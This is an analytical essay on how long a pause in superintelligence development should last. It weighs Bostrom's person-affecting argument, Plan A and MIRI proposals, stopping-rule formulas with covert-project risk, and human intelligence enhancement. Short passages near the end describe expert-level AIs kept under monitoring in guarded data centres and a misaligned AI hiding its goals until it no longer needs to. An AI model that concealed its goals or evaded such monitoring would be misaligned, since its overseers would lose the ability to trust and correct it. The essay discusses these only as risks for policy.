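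A commenter objected that the paper never estimates how likely medicine that slows ageing is, even though it could change the answer more than most variables. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that arrives within five years and slows ageing by 90%. A 50-year wait would then harm people now alive less than a ten-year wait would without the treatment. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. A pause that left people free to use existing AI for medical research could therefore become less harmful to people now alive as it went on.

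In his most elaborate model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and developers test it repeatedly while they improve it. Under the best policy, they launch after an average of 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1%, and after nearly nine years if it was 99%. A pause that ends when the tests go well does better than one with a fixed end date, provided the people in charge would wait after a bad result.

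### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom originally planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but he explains in a note above the online version that he left this for future work that "might never get done". He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the interests of digital minds, and he doesn't model outcomes worse than death. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible morality.

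These disclaimers infuriate Häggström in *Full speed ahead!* Häggström, a mathematician, counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, but he accuses Bostrom of arguing for recklessness in a way that lets Bostrom disown the conclusion later. He thinks scholars are responsible for which half of an analysis they publish first, particularly when the other half may come too late. He most fears that policymakers will take the paper literally.

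That worry has some basis. Jack Clark (2026) covered the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his readers include people who build these systems. The heading omits the restriction to existing people and the advice to pause near the end, although a line below it mentions that pausing might make sense at that stage. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper this loosely, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible.

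### What existing people want

A person-affecting view could count everything that existing people care about, but Bostrom's models count only the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised the earlier objection about the patient's wishes, and Bostrom answered each of his examples. Parents who care about their children have a reason to wait longer, but children also care about their ageing parents, and Bostrom expects the two to roughly cancel out. In his view, a wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he postponed. For people who want to live in a world they can understand, he thinks AI could help by explaining it better.

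The wishes of parents and children probably don't cancel out. Many people also care about their unborn grandchildren, who have no parents or grandparents in the calculation whose impatience could balance theirs. Häggström similarly objects that the model leaves out his concern for future generations. He suspects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

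Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. He also doubted that societies think this way, since almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive could expect a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and often leave debts to the next generation. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

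Both sides can be right, because caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. Even a little concern makes the best wait much longer. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and assumed that people were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. If people were willing to give up half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the commenter tried.

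These results seem more useful than either pure view. Existing people's life expectancy falls slowly as the date moves away from the one that is best for them, so they can make their descendants much safer while losing fairly little. However, the calculation relies on the same optimistic figure of 1,400 years. Somebody who expected only a modest extension of life would have much less to give up.

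### Consent, and who would choose the date

Häggström thinks the paper's worst omission is consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar objection from Kulveit by returning to the surgery comparison, in which the patient makes the final decision but someone else can still analyse the options to help him. Bostrom added that whoever decides about AI, the process will probably not be morally ideal, so it is worth asking what different people should want from it.

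This answers the charge that the analysis assumes a planner who overrules everyone, but it doesn't settle whether people who object should have to bear the risk. A patient who consents to surgery risks only his own life, while a company or government that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's.

People would also have good reasons to disagree about the launch date. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should usually want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The best date also moves earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off. It moves later if about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age seems unattractive largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

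It is hard to predict which group would have more influence. A LessWrong post, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, suggests that elderly politicians in Western countries will have a personal reason to rush. Bostrom describes the opposite danger. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the pause may never end.

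The basic formula does not lead to endless delay, although one reader thought the model would justify another three-year wait for each year's population. The acceptable risk r* is the same whenever one calculates it, so the wait ends with a launch once research has reduced the actual risk to that level.

A defender of Bostrom's paper and an opponent also disagreed about whether a pause harms people or merely withholds a benefit. The defender argued that a government that stops researchers from developing a cure harms the patients who die, just as a gunman would by preventing a surgeon from operating. The opponent replied that the disease kills them, and that patients have no right to discoveries nobody has made yet. On the defender's view, supporters of a pause need a stronger justification than they would for failing to fund medical research. But he conceded that his case for faster development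 largely depended on the risk from AI being low.

### Two separate reasons to hurry

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argued against a pause on 30 November with the slogan "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom had used nearly the same words in his paper. The slogan can mean that everyone now alive will eventually die of something, which is almost certainly true without a medical revolution. It can also mean that humanity will die out, which is far from certain on any timescale that matters to a pause.

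Ordinary mortality would be a reason to hurry even without any risk of nuclear war or pandemics. It is a strong reason on the person-affecting view but a negligible one on the impersonal view, since other people will be born and humanity will go on. Background risk from nuclear war and pandemics matters enormously on the impersonal view because it could end humanity.

Background risk adds little to the dangers that people alive today already face. Forecasts discussed earlier put the chance of a non-AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity at about 0.1% a year. Even if such disasters killed half of humanity on average, they would add only about 0.05 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of death. Ordinary causes already account for 0.75%, fifteen times as much.

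Bostrom points out that a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could devastate people now alive even if humanity later recovered. He thinks the person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious AI development if people could somehow become safe, both individually and collectively.

The measures that would make waiting less harmful depend on whose lives count. Arms control and better air filters would reduce background risk but prevent only a small share of ordinary deaths. A treatment for ageing would greatly weaken the person-affecting case for haste but do almost nothing to prevent a nuclear war.

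## Proposed lengths, from a decade to a century and beyond

People who want to delay superintelligence have suggested waits from ten years to a million years. Most of them fear misaligned AI, but they disagree about how quickly research could make a launch safe, how long an agreement would hold, and whether the world would be any wiser after the wait.

### Who suggests what

Some suggestions come from detailed plans and others from a few sentences in an online discussion. *A Narrow Path* is a plan by ControlAI, a campaign group. Lightcone is the organisation that runs LessWrong. The million years in the last row is for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it wants from the future before doing anything irreversible.

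| Length | Who suggests it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 years, or longer if necessary | Plan A | Expert-level AIs need time to solve alignment, but the deal may not last |
| 15 to 30 years, or more than 25 with a full shutdown | A Lightcone employee | Tight limits on chips would slow AI even if research continued |
| 20 years | *A Narrow Path* | Governments need time to build institutions that can control AI |
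| Possibly decades | Scher and colleagues | Alignment may be very hard |
| About 100 years | A commenter on *AI 2040* | The great powers may become friendlier |
| Centuries | A forum commenter | AI resembles the great transitions in evolution, which took far longer |
| 200 or 1,000 years | A participant in another forum discussion | Civilisation may become wiser, and even slightly better odds would justify the wait |
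| Perhaps a million years | The philosopher William MacAskill | Humanity should decide carefully what to do with its future |

The range of 30 to 100 years combines separate proposals, and nobody in the table suggests it as a whole. Thirty years is the top of the Lightcone employee's estimate, and 100 years is the commenter's figure.

The million-year figure is a poor guide to the length of an AI pause. Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* mentions it alongside Ord's support for a long reflection. But in *The Precipice*, Ord puts the reflection after humanity has brought existential risk down to a very low level, when waiting carries little risk. An AI pause would start while other dangers remained. Barnett's forecast is more useful. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Somebody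 would then have to decide when to end the pause, even if nobody had planned for it.

The participant who mentioned 1,000 years thought that such a delay would be worth it for one extra percentage point of success. Even at a background risk of 0.001% a year, the lowest figure the evidence supports, waiting a thousand years would add about one percentage point of risk, so the trade is hard to defend unless the wait also makes the world much safer. Another participant hoped that it would, arguing that societies sometimes get worse over centuries but have improved over millennia. A third gave the admittedly unrealistic example of a world order that collapses during the wait, leaving its successors racing to build superintelligence.

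The commenter who suggested a century thought the world might move as far towards democracy and peace in the next hundred years as Europe has since 1926. If the United States and China were then as friendly as France and Germany are now, he would feel much better about restarting AI development. But Europe's hundred years included the Second World War, so a century can go very badly before it ends well.

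### Plan A's timetable

In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, though AI continues to improve during much of that time. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". The table combines dates from Gan's paper on pause agreements with details from Astral Codex Ten and *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide to the plan.

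| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race |
| About 2030 | They declare their chips, and all new training stops while they negotiate |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models under a capability limit that both governments raise together |
| 2035 | Development pauses at the level of top human experts |
| 2035 to 2040 | Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment |
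| About 2040 | Aligned AIs take control of the most dangerous decisions, and superintelligence follows |

According to 80,000 Hours, the plan's last date can move, because the pause at expert level can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Kokotajlo is not sure that a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could finish the research in a few years. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted Plan A.

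A full shutdown under Plan S need not last longer. Plan A, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, says that the best versions of Plan S would stop making AI more capable, give the world several years to think, and then resume. It would favor such a shutdown if the deal seemed likely to be stable and more capable AIs seemed likely to do little for safety. It chooses a different course because, in its view, even a well-run shutdown could collapse into another race "within a decade or so".

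Because little is known about how hard alignment is, Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prepare for a long halt, which leaders could end early if the problem turned out to be easier than expected. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might also be too short. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI research agenda, divides the halt into a short-term pause of months to years, which gives time to design the second phase, and a long-term moratorium of years or more.

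Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the strictest ban, don't think it could last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on their book's website, they predict that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that somebody would get around the ban. They think safety research could hasten this, because people studying today's models would probably learn enough to build more efficient ones long before they learned enough to align them. They also don't want a permanent ban. They guess it would require draconian control of what people think and do, but they would oppose it even if it didn't, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be. They want the ban to last several decades, mainly to allow time for human enhancement.

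### Why decades and not centuries

In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed text to Plan A, gave four reasons to end a pause within decades. He ranked the first three by importance and added the fourth separately.

His biggest worry is that the deal will fail, so he would want the world to get what it wants from it within a decade or two. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A estimates a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A constant rate of 6.5% a year would give that result, more than twice the 3% that the history of START suggests. At 6.5%, a pause would have a 27% chance of lasting 20 years and about one chance in 700 of lasting a century. These figures count serious impairment as failure, so the chance of a complete breakdown is lower.

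Alexander's second reason is hidden chips. Plan A's team thinks a covert project would need a decade or more, and he wants to finish before then. His third reason is that better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university laboratory do dangerous training. He wants to finish before that too, which again means within a few decades.

Alexander's fourth reason, which is the basis for the stopping rule, is that other dangers add up during the wait. These include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, mirror life, falling birth rates and failing politics. He doesn't worry much about them over five years. He thinks these dangers alone would allow a slightly longer wait than his first three reasons, but still one measured in decades.

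That ranking roughly fits the evidence. An annual breakdown rate of 3% is thirty times an annual background risk of 0.1%, although many breakdowns would not end in catastrophe. Falling birth rates and failing politics belong more with his first reason than his fourth, because they could easily break a treaty but are unlikely to end humanity. His case against a pause lasting centuries depends mostly on whether governments can keep an agreement for that long. If they could, nuclear war and pandemics alone would not always rule out a century-long pause.

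The risk of collapse is also not enough by itself to justify ending a pause early. A pause that will probably fail in year 30 is still useful for 30 years. Ending it in year 15 helps only if the planned launch would be enough safer than the race that might follow a collapse to make up for the lost research.

### Adding covert projects to the stopping rule

Covert projects enter the stopping rule in the same way as a breakdown of the pause did. Let c be the yearly chance that a covert project launches superintelligence, and let q be the chance that its launch ends in existential catastrophe, including permanent tyranny by whoever controls it. Waiting then improves the odds as long as

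−r′ > λ(1 − r) + c(q − r)

If transition risk falls at rate k, the risk worth accepting at a sanctioned launch is

r* = (λ + cq)/(k + λ + c)

Nobody can measure c, so this is only an illustration. The Plan A team guesses that a covert project has a 10% chance of reaching expert level undetected by 2040, or about 1% a year. In the worked case, background risk is 0.1% a year and transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If a covert launch would also have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, a c of 1% raises the acceptable risk from about 1% to 5.4% and shortens the best wait from 39 years to 22.

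A constant c is unrealistic, since a secret project is unlikely to succeed in its first few years. But the rule depends only on current dangers. If a covert launch were impossible for the first 15 years and had a 1% chance each year afterwards, the best wait would still be 22 years. If c started at zero and rose by 0.1 percentage points each year, the best wait would be about 18 years.

The same formula can include the risk of a breakdown. With a 3% yearly chance that the pause collapses into a race, a 1% chance of a covert launch, and a 50% risk of catastrophe in either case, the best wait is about 12 years, close to Plan A's decade, and the acceptable risk is about 15%. This result assumes that neither the racing companies nor the secret team would use anything safety researchers had learned. If they used all of it, and their haste only doubled the remaining risk, the best wait would be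 about 34 years. Someone who expects safety research to be used after a breakdown therefore has good reason to want a much longer pause than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else.

### How much depends on the speed of research

The table shows the best wait, in years, when transition risk starts at 50%. The last column adds a 1% yearly chance of a covert launch that carries a 50% risk of catastrophe.

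| Yearly fall in transition risk (k) | Background risk 0.01% | Background risk 0.1% | Background risk 0.3% | Background risk 0.1%, with covert projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| 10% | 62 | 39 | 28 | 22 |
| 5% | 110 | 65 | 44 | 33 |
| 2% | 231 | 118 | 67 | 47 |

The speed of safety research matters at least as much as background risk. If background risk is 0.1% and transition risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 39 years. Tripling background risk to 0.3% shortens the wait to 28 years, while slowing the fall in transition risk to 2% a year lengthens it to 118. People who agree about the risks of nuclear war and pandemics could therefore still want pauses that differ by nearly 80 years.

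Covert projects make the exact background risk less important. At the same 10% rate of research and a 1% yearly chance of a covert launch, lowering background risk from 0.1% to 0.01% would lengthen the best wait only from 22 years to 24. Anyone who accepts that 1% estimate can therefore set a date to resume without first settling how likely a nuclear war is to end humanity.

Slow research can justify a longer wait, but only up to a point, because very slow research gains too little to be worth the danger of waiting. With a starting risk of 50% and steady progress, the best wait is at most about 0.23/λ at any pace of research, where λ is the annual background risk. That limit is about 230 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year and 77 years if it is 0.3%. A 1,000-year pause could be best only if the background risk were below about 0.023% a year.

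The limit is higher for people who are more pessimistic about launching today. If a launch now had a 90% chance of failing, the best wait at a background risk of 0.1% could be up to about 600 years. This helps explain why people who want the longest pauses often think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

A 1% yearly chance of a covert launch would lower the limit again, to about 58 years for a starting risk of 50% and a background risk of 0.1%. With the same starting and background risks, a century would be the best length only if that chance stayed below about 0.4% a year. The commenter who wanted a century also proposed destroying the chip factories, and his proposal makes little sense without that step or something equally drastic.

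### A decade with expert AIs or decades without them

Plan A and the MIRI treaty would hold AI at very different capability levels during a pause. Plan A's expert-level AIs might do far more safety research than people could, but they might also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the one-off risk of training a more capable model, which a pause removes, from the risk of running existing models, which recurs every month of the pause.

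Invented figures illustrate the choice between pausing with today's models and pausing with expert-level AIs. Suppose transition risk starts at 50%, research with today's models lowers it by 5% a year, and background risk is 0.1% a year. The best wait is then 65 years, with about a 92% chance of success. Now suppose that expert-level AIs let research lower transition risk by 50% a year, but using them adds a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. The best wait falls to about six years, with nearly the same chance of success, 91%, though that estimate leaves out the risk of building expert-level AIs.

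The risk of covert projects favors the faster plan. If there is a 1% chance each year that one launches, and a 50% chance of disaster if it does, the long halt's chance of success falls to 77%, while the faster plan, which uses expert AIs, still has an 89% chance. But if running those AIs added a 5% risk each year instead of 1%, the faster plan's chance would fall to about 75% and it would lose its advantage.

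Scher and colleagues doubt that the AIs would be helpful enough or safe enough. The first AIs able to do this research might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The AIs would also have to want to help, or people would have to get useful work out of AIs that didn't. Scher and colleagues consider each of these unlikely. Plan A relies mainly on containing the AIs in guarded data centres, where people and other AIs monitor them. Nobody has tried this with AIs at the level of top human experts, so its yearly risk could be well below 1% or well above 5%.

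### Ending on a date or on a condition

To set a fixed date, planners have to guess how fast safety research will go. Suppose that background risk is 0.1% a year, transition risk starts at 50%, and research is equally likely to cut transition risk by 20% a year or by only 2%. A planner who could wait to see which was true would launch after 23 years in the first case and 118 in the second, with a 91% chance of success on average. A planner who had to pick one date would do best with about 83 years and an 88% chance. If the research went well, people would wait 60 years longer than necessary. A date ten years away, which governments would find much easier to accept, would give only a 75% chance.

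Most recent proposals therefore set conditions for resuming. According to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, signed by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton among others, asks for a ban until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. Scher and colleagues suggest stricter tests. Alignment researchers might need several years of success at solving problems. Resuming would also require agreement that their methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a single cautious project that the whole world could monitor. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

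Each extra condition for resuming could lengthen the pause, even one that has little to do with transition risk. Mass unemployment would be a serious problem, but waiting ten more years to solve it would add as much background risk as waiting ten more years for better alignment. Public support is different because it concerns whether anyone has the right to take the risk. A majority could support an unsafe launch or oppose a fairly safe one.

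Gan shows why governments cannot always promise both a safe launch and a launch date. In his example, going from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed, and regulators allow a further 12. They also cap the monthly chance of catastrophe. To stay under the cap, safety research has to halve the danger of the final model nearly six times, which takes at least 17 of the 30 months even with all the available computing power. If research turned out to be only half as productive as Gan assumes, regulators would have to either delay the launch or accept more risk than the cap allows.

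Such a cap also has to limit the total risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of 1% a month for each company. A company that stayed at that limit throughout a five-year pause would have a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe before anybody launched superintelligence. A monthly limit that is low enough for a quick transition might be far too high for a long pause with dangerous models running.

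Conditions for ending a pause also have weaknesses. Transition risk can't be measured directly, so a government that wants to resume could choose optimistic assessors. A condition that nobody can meet would make the pause permanent without anyone deciding that it should be. A review date is a reasonable compromise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally required its members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to continue, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could require a similar decision every five or ten years but keep the pause in force unless members agreed that the conditions had been met.

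At each review, members would need to consider dangers outside the laboratory as well as safety research. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert launch against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence. In the worked case, the acceptable risk of catastrophe is about 1% if there are no covert projects, 5% if they have a 1% chance of launching each year, and 17% if they have a 5% chance. Before accepting a 17% risk, governments should do everything they can to find and stop the secret project. Cutting its yearly chance of launching from 5% to 1% would extend the best wait from about 11 years to 22.

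## Whether a pause must end with scaling

Plans for ending a pause usually assume that developers will resume scaling and then launch superintelligence. That assumption combines three claims: that the pause must end, that it must end in superintelligence, and that the superintelligence must come from scaling up today's methods. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want superintelligence eventually, but not from scaling.

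Nuclear war and pandemics are a reason to reach a safer world by any route. They are a reason to resume scaling only if it would get there much sooner than the alternatives, or if no alternative works. Covert projects are a stronger reason to resume scaling, because a secret team would almost certainly use known methods and could finish while everyone else was still working on a slower method.

### How long a safer method is worth waiting for

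Suppose safety research on scaled-up models stalls, so that launching one always carries the same risk, r. Suppose also that another method would carry a risk of only 1% but would take D more years. If background risk is λ, the slower method gives humanity better odds as long as

e^(−λD) × 0.99 > 1 − r

The table shows the value of r at which the two choices are equally good. The last column adds a 1% yearly chance of a covert launch that has a 50% risk of catastrophe.

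| Extra years for the slower method | Background risk 0.01% | Background risk 0.1% | Background risk 0.1%, with covert projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 16% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 24% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 10% | 37% |

With no covert projects and a background risk of 0.1%, waiting 50 years for the safer method would be worthwhile if a scaled-up launch had more than about a 6% chance of catastrophe. Covert projects raise that threshold to 24%. They therefore give somebody who thinks scaling is fairly safe a good reason to choose it, but not somebody who puts its risk at 50%.

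The slower method might also fail. If it had a 50% chance of working, and people returned to scaling if it failed, the break-even risk for a 50-year wait would rise from 6% to 10% without covert projects, and from 24% to 33% with them.

### Enhancing human intelligence first

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a pause to make people smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that alignment is probably solvable but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who thought they had learned to make gold. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when an experiment fails, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own errors in advance.

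The enhanced researchers would then design a superintelligence they understood, instead of growing one through training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these researchers to have ordinary human motives, but accept that the group might try to seize power. The two are unsure whether enhancement would work and want people to explore other options too. They are more certain that enhancement can't save anyone during an AI race, because even enhanced researchers might need decades.

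The main proposals would alter the germline, meaning embryos or the cells that produce sperm and eggs. One advocate, TsviBT, spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI. In *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026), he expects an enhanced child to begin contributing after 15 to 20 years, while a critic in the same discussion thought 20 to 25 more likely. A supporter in the discussion of *AI 2040* believed germline methods would very probably add two standard deviations of intelligence, about 30 IQ points, in the first generation, and could well add three to six standard deviations.

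Geneticists are much further from doing this than those numbers suggest. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Heritable polygenic editing* that editing tens or hundreds of the gene variants that cause common diseases might become possible in about 30 years. They modelled diseases and traits such as cholesterol, not intelligence. A single variant typically shifts a trait by less than 1% of a standard deviation. If intelligence follows that pattern, adding two standard deviations would take at least 200 successful changes.

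Researchers would also have to know which variants to change. Visscher and colleagues note that very few variants are known with certainty to cause common diseases, and that one variant often affects several traits. In their model, editing ten variants cuts the risk of coronary artery disease 32-fold, but only about 10-fold if the two most important variants turn out to have no effect. Choosing among unedited embryos could not replace editing, because a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation.

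Current clinical work is far more modest. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by a genetic score for breast cancer risk with choosing them by standard quality grades. The two methods' picks typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that Origin Genomics, a New York company, was still trying to show that repairing disease genes in embryos is worth the risk.

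Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. GeneSmith and kman (2023) proposed this in *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing may be possible*. In the 2026 discussion of *AI 2040*, kman called that post "very overly optimistic" and said the idea would need big breakthroughs in editing genes and delivering the edits. A manager of a cell therapy laboratory had commented on the original post that choosing and making the edits is relatively easy, but getting the editing machinery into enough cells of a living person is hard. kman still wants to pursue adult enhancement, but thinks germline engineering is much more likely to work within a couple of decades.

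TsviBT also expects methods of enhancing adult intelligence to take decades. He points out in his *FAQ* that billions of living people provide evidence about which genes matter, while nobody has comparable data on treatments for adult brains. Each experiment could take months or years, and adult brains have lost much of their flexibility. He thinks copying a human brain into a computer would work, but would take longer than germline engineering and be very dangerous. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* was more hopeful about brain implants, and doubted there was time for even one enhanced generation.

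If the technology takes 20 to 30 years and the children take another 20 to grow up, enhanced researchers would start work 40 to 50 years into a pause. At a 3% yearly chance of breakdown, the pause would have a 22% to 30% chance of lasting that long.

Enhancement could still be very valuable if ordinary research is slow. Suppose transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year until enhanced researchers arrive in year 40, then by 20% a year. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the enhanced researchers would shorten the best wait from 118 years to 59 and raise the chance of success from 85% to 94%. If there were also a 1% chance of a covert launch each year, they would raise the chance of success only from 66% to 75%, and covert launches would account for more than three-quarters of the remaining risk.

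TsviBT calculates the value of speed differently, assuming that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year and would always be fatal. On those assumptions, saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50 cuts existential risk by about five percentage points. But AGI would also have an 87% chance of arriving before year 40, so enhancement on this timetable would usually come too late without a pause. He agrees that a pause comes first, but argues that bringing a long-term solution forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

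Enhancement would do nothing about nuclear war or pandemics while the children were growing up. Later, it could reduce or increase the risks. TsviBT (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that a world with millions of geniuses would have less reason to gamble on AGI and more resources for policing it. He concedes that many of them might also work on making AI more capable. A few could design diseases, and a state could recruit others for a secret AI project.

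Another objection is that enhancement could divide humanity. A critic of TsviBT's proposal imagined Bulgarians embracing the technology, Romanians banning it, and the Bulgarians coming to treat the Romanians as inferiors. TsviBT replied that enhanced children would differ too much from each other to form a distinct group, and that the technology should be cheap and open to everyone. Wide access would help prevent division within a country that allowed the technology, but not between that country and a neighbour that banned it.

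### Stopping at expert level

Supporters of Plan A's stop at expert level accept that some scaling is necessary, but not that it has to continue to superintelligence. Reaching expert level would take years, while germline enhancement might take half a century.

Expert-level AIs could reduce background risk while people waited, for example by designing vaccines or improving inspections. But they would also add risk, so a long pause at this level makes sense only if they remove more than they add. If background risk were 0.1% a year and the AIs removed nine-tenths of it, running them would make waiting safer only if their own yearly chance of causing a catastrophe were below 0.09%. If they also cut the yearly chance of a covert launch from 1% to 0.2%, and such a launch had a 50% risk of catastrophe, the limit would rise to about 0.5%.

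The earlier comparison of fast and slow research included an assumed 1% added risk per year from running expert AIs. That risk was tolerable over six years, but it would add up to 63% over a century. Expert-level AI could therefore be a good level to pause at for several years of safety research but too risky to stay at indefinitely.

Nobody could easily tell which side of the limit the AIs were on. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo warned that a misaligned AI might understand its situation and hide its goals until it no longer needed to. Ten years without an accident would then be weak evidence that the yearly risk was low. An agreement would also have to survive very fast change in the world. In the Plan A scenario, governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037.

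Expert-level AIs would make it harder for a covert project to overtake the rest of the world through ordinary scaling, unless spies stole the models and the project used them for its own research.

### A design that people understand

Kokotajlo hopes that expert-level AIs would help develop systems that people could understand more reliably or even prove safe. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced humans to do much the same. The three disagree more about who should invent such systems than about whether the world needs them.

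Neither side can say how long it would take. TsviBT compares solving alignment to the ancient Greeks reaching the Moon, perhaps within 15 years. Kokotajlo is more optimistic, but expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps restart some training with a different design. Work on a new design would do nothing to prevent a war or a pandemic in the meantime.

A safer design would probably also take more money, time or computing power. Kokotajlo compares this to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive to build. The extra burden would be a serious handicap in a close race, but less so against a covert project with few chips. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the world's chips, open projects would have about 66 times as much computing power as the secret one. Even if the safer design needed ten times as much computing power, open projects would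 be ahead by a factor of six or seven, provided they had kept their chips and were allowed to use them.

Their chips would not help if the covert project finished before anybody had invented the design. But if the new design needed little computing power and were clearly safer, a secret team would have its own reasons to adopt it, since its members presumably don't want to die either. Publishing it would then make a covert launch less dangerous. Publishing a design that needed a lot of computing power would help much less, because a team with few chips might not be able to use it.

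### Never building it

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a common objection to delay, that humanity would never build powerful AI and would "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the alternative to making AGI go well is to wait for an asteroid to hit. Both dangers are too remote to matter much for a policy covering the next thousand years.

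Scott Alexander once estimated a more than 50% chance that, without AI, the next hundred years would leave people dead or "careening towards Venezuela". That is about 0.7% a year, many times the published estimates of background risk. But his estimate includes economic and political decline as well as extinction, and countries can recover from decline.

Giving up superintelligence forever can be the best choice if background risk falls fast enough that its total over all future time stays small. The same must be true of the risk from covert projects. If the yearly chance of a covert launch started at 1% and fell by 10% a year, the chance that none ever happened would be about 90%. If it fell by only 1% a year, the chance of no launch would be 37%. If the yearly chance stayed at 0.1%, a covert launch would be more likely than not within 700 years.

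People could plausibly keep reducing the background risk from nuclear war and pandemics for centuries through disarmament, better medicine and better government. The chance that a covert project succeeds seems less likely to keep falling, because algorithms keep improving and more countries are learning to make advanced chips. Covert projects are therefore a stronger argument against a permanent pause than nuclear war and pandemics are. Strict limits on research and chipmaking might reverse the trend, but governments would have to enforce them indefinitely.

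Progress could continue even if humanity gave up superintelligence permanently. TsviBT suggests that enhanced people could supply much of what others want from AGI, including cures for cancer and ageing, and could find ways to maintain a stronger ban. On this view, enhancement might replace superintelligence rather than prepare for it.

### A pause that nobody ends

Some people worry mainly that a pause might never end. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary pause could become permanent through inertia. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. In the United States, building nuclear plants remained legal, but capacity hardly grew after 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules.

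Other pauses ended quickly, including the one that scientists adopted in 1974 for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. One of Barnett's examples, the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, fits both patterns. It broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, but a treaty made it permanent in 1963 for tests above ground.

Barnett thought AI especially likely to follow the German pattern. It might take developers decades, or even centuries, to prove that an AI was not hiding its intentions. Overhang would make resuming look more dangerous the longer the pause lasted, which would give governments another reason to extend it.

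Bostrom compares repeatedly postponing a launch to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Whenever the launch date arrives, people may prefer a slightly later one. Competition would normally end these delays, but under a worldwide agreement AI development couldn't continue anywhere. He thinks a pause is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for technical reasons.

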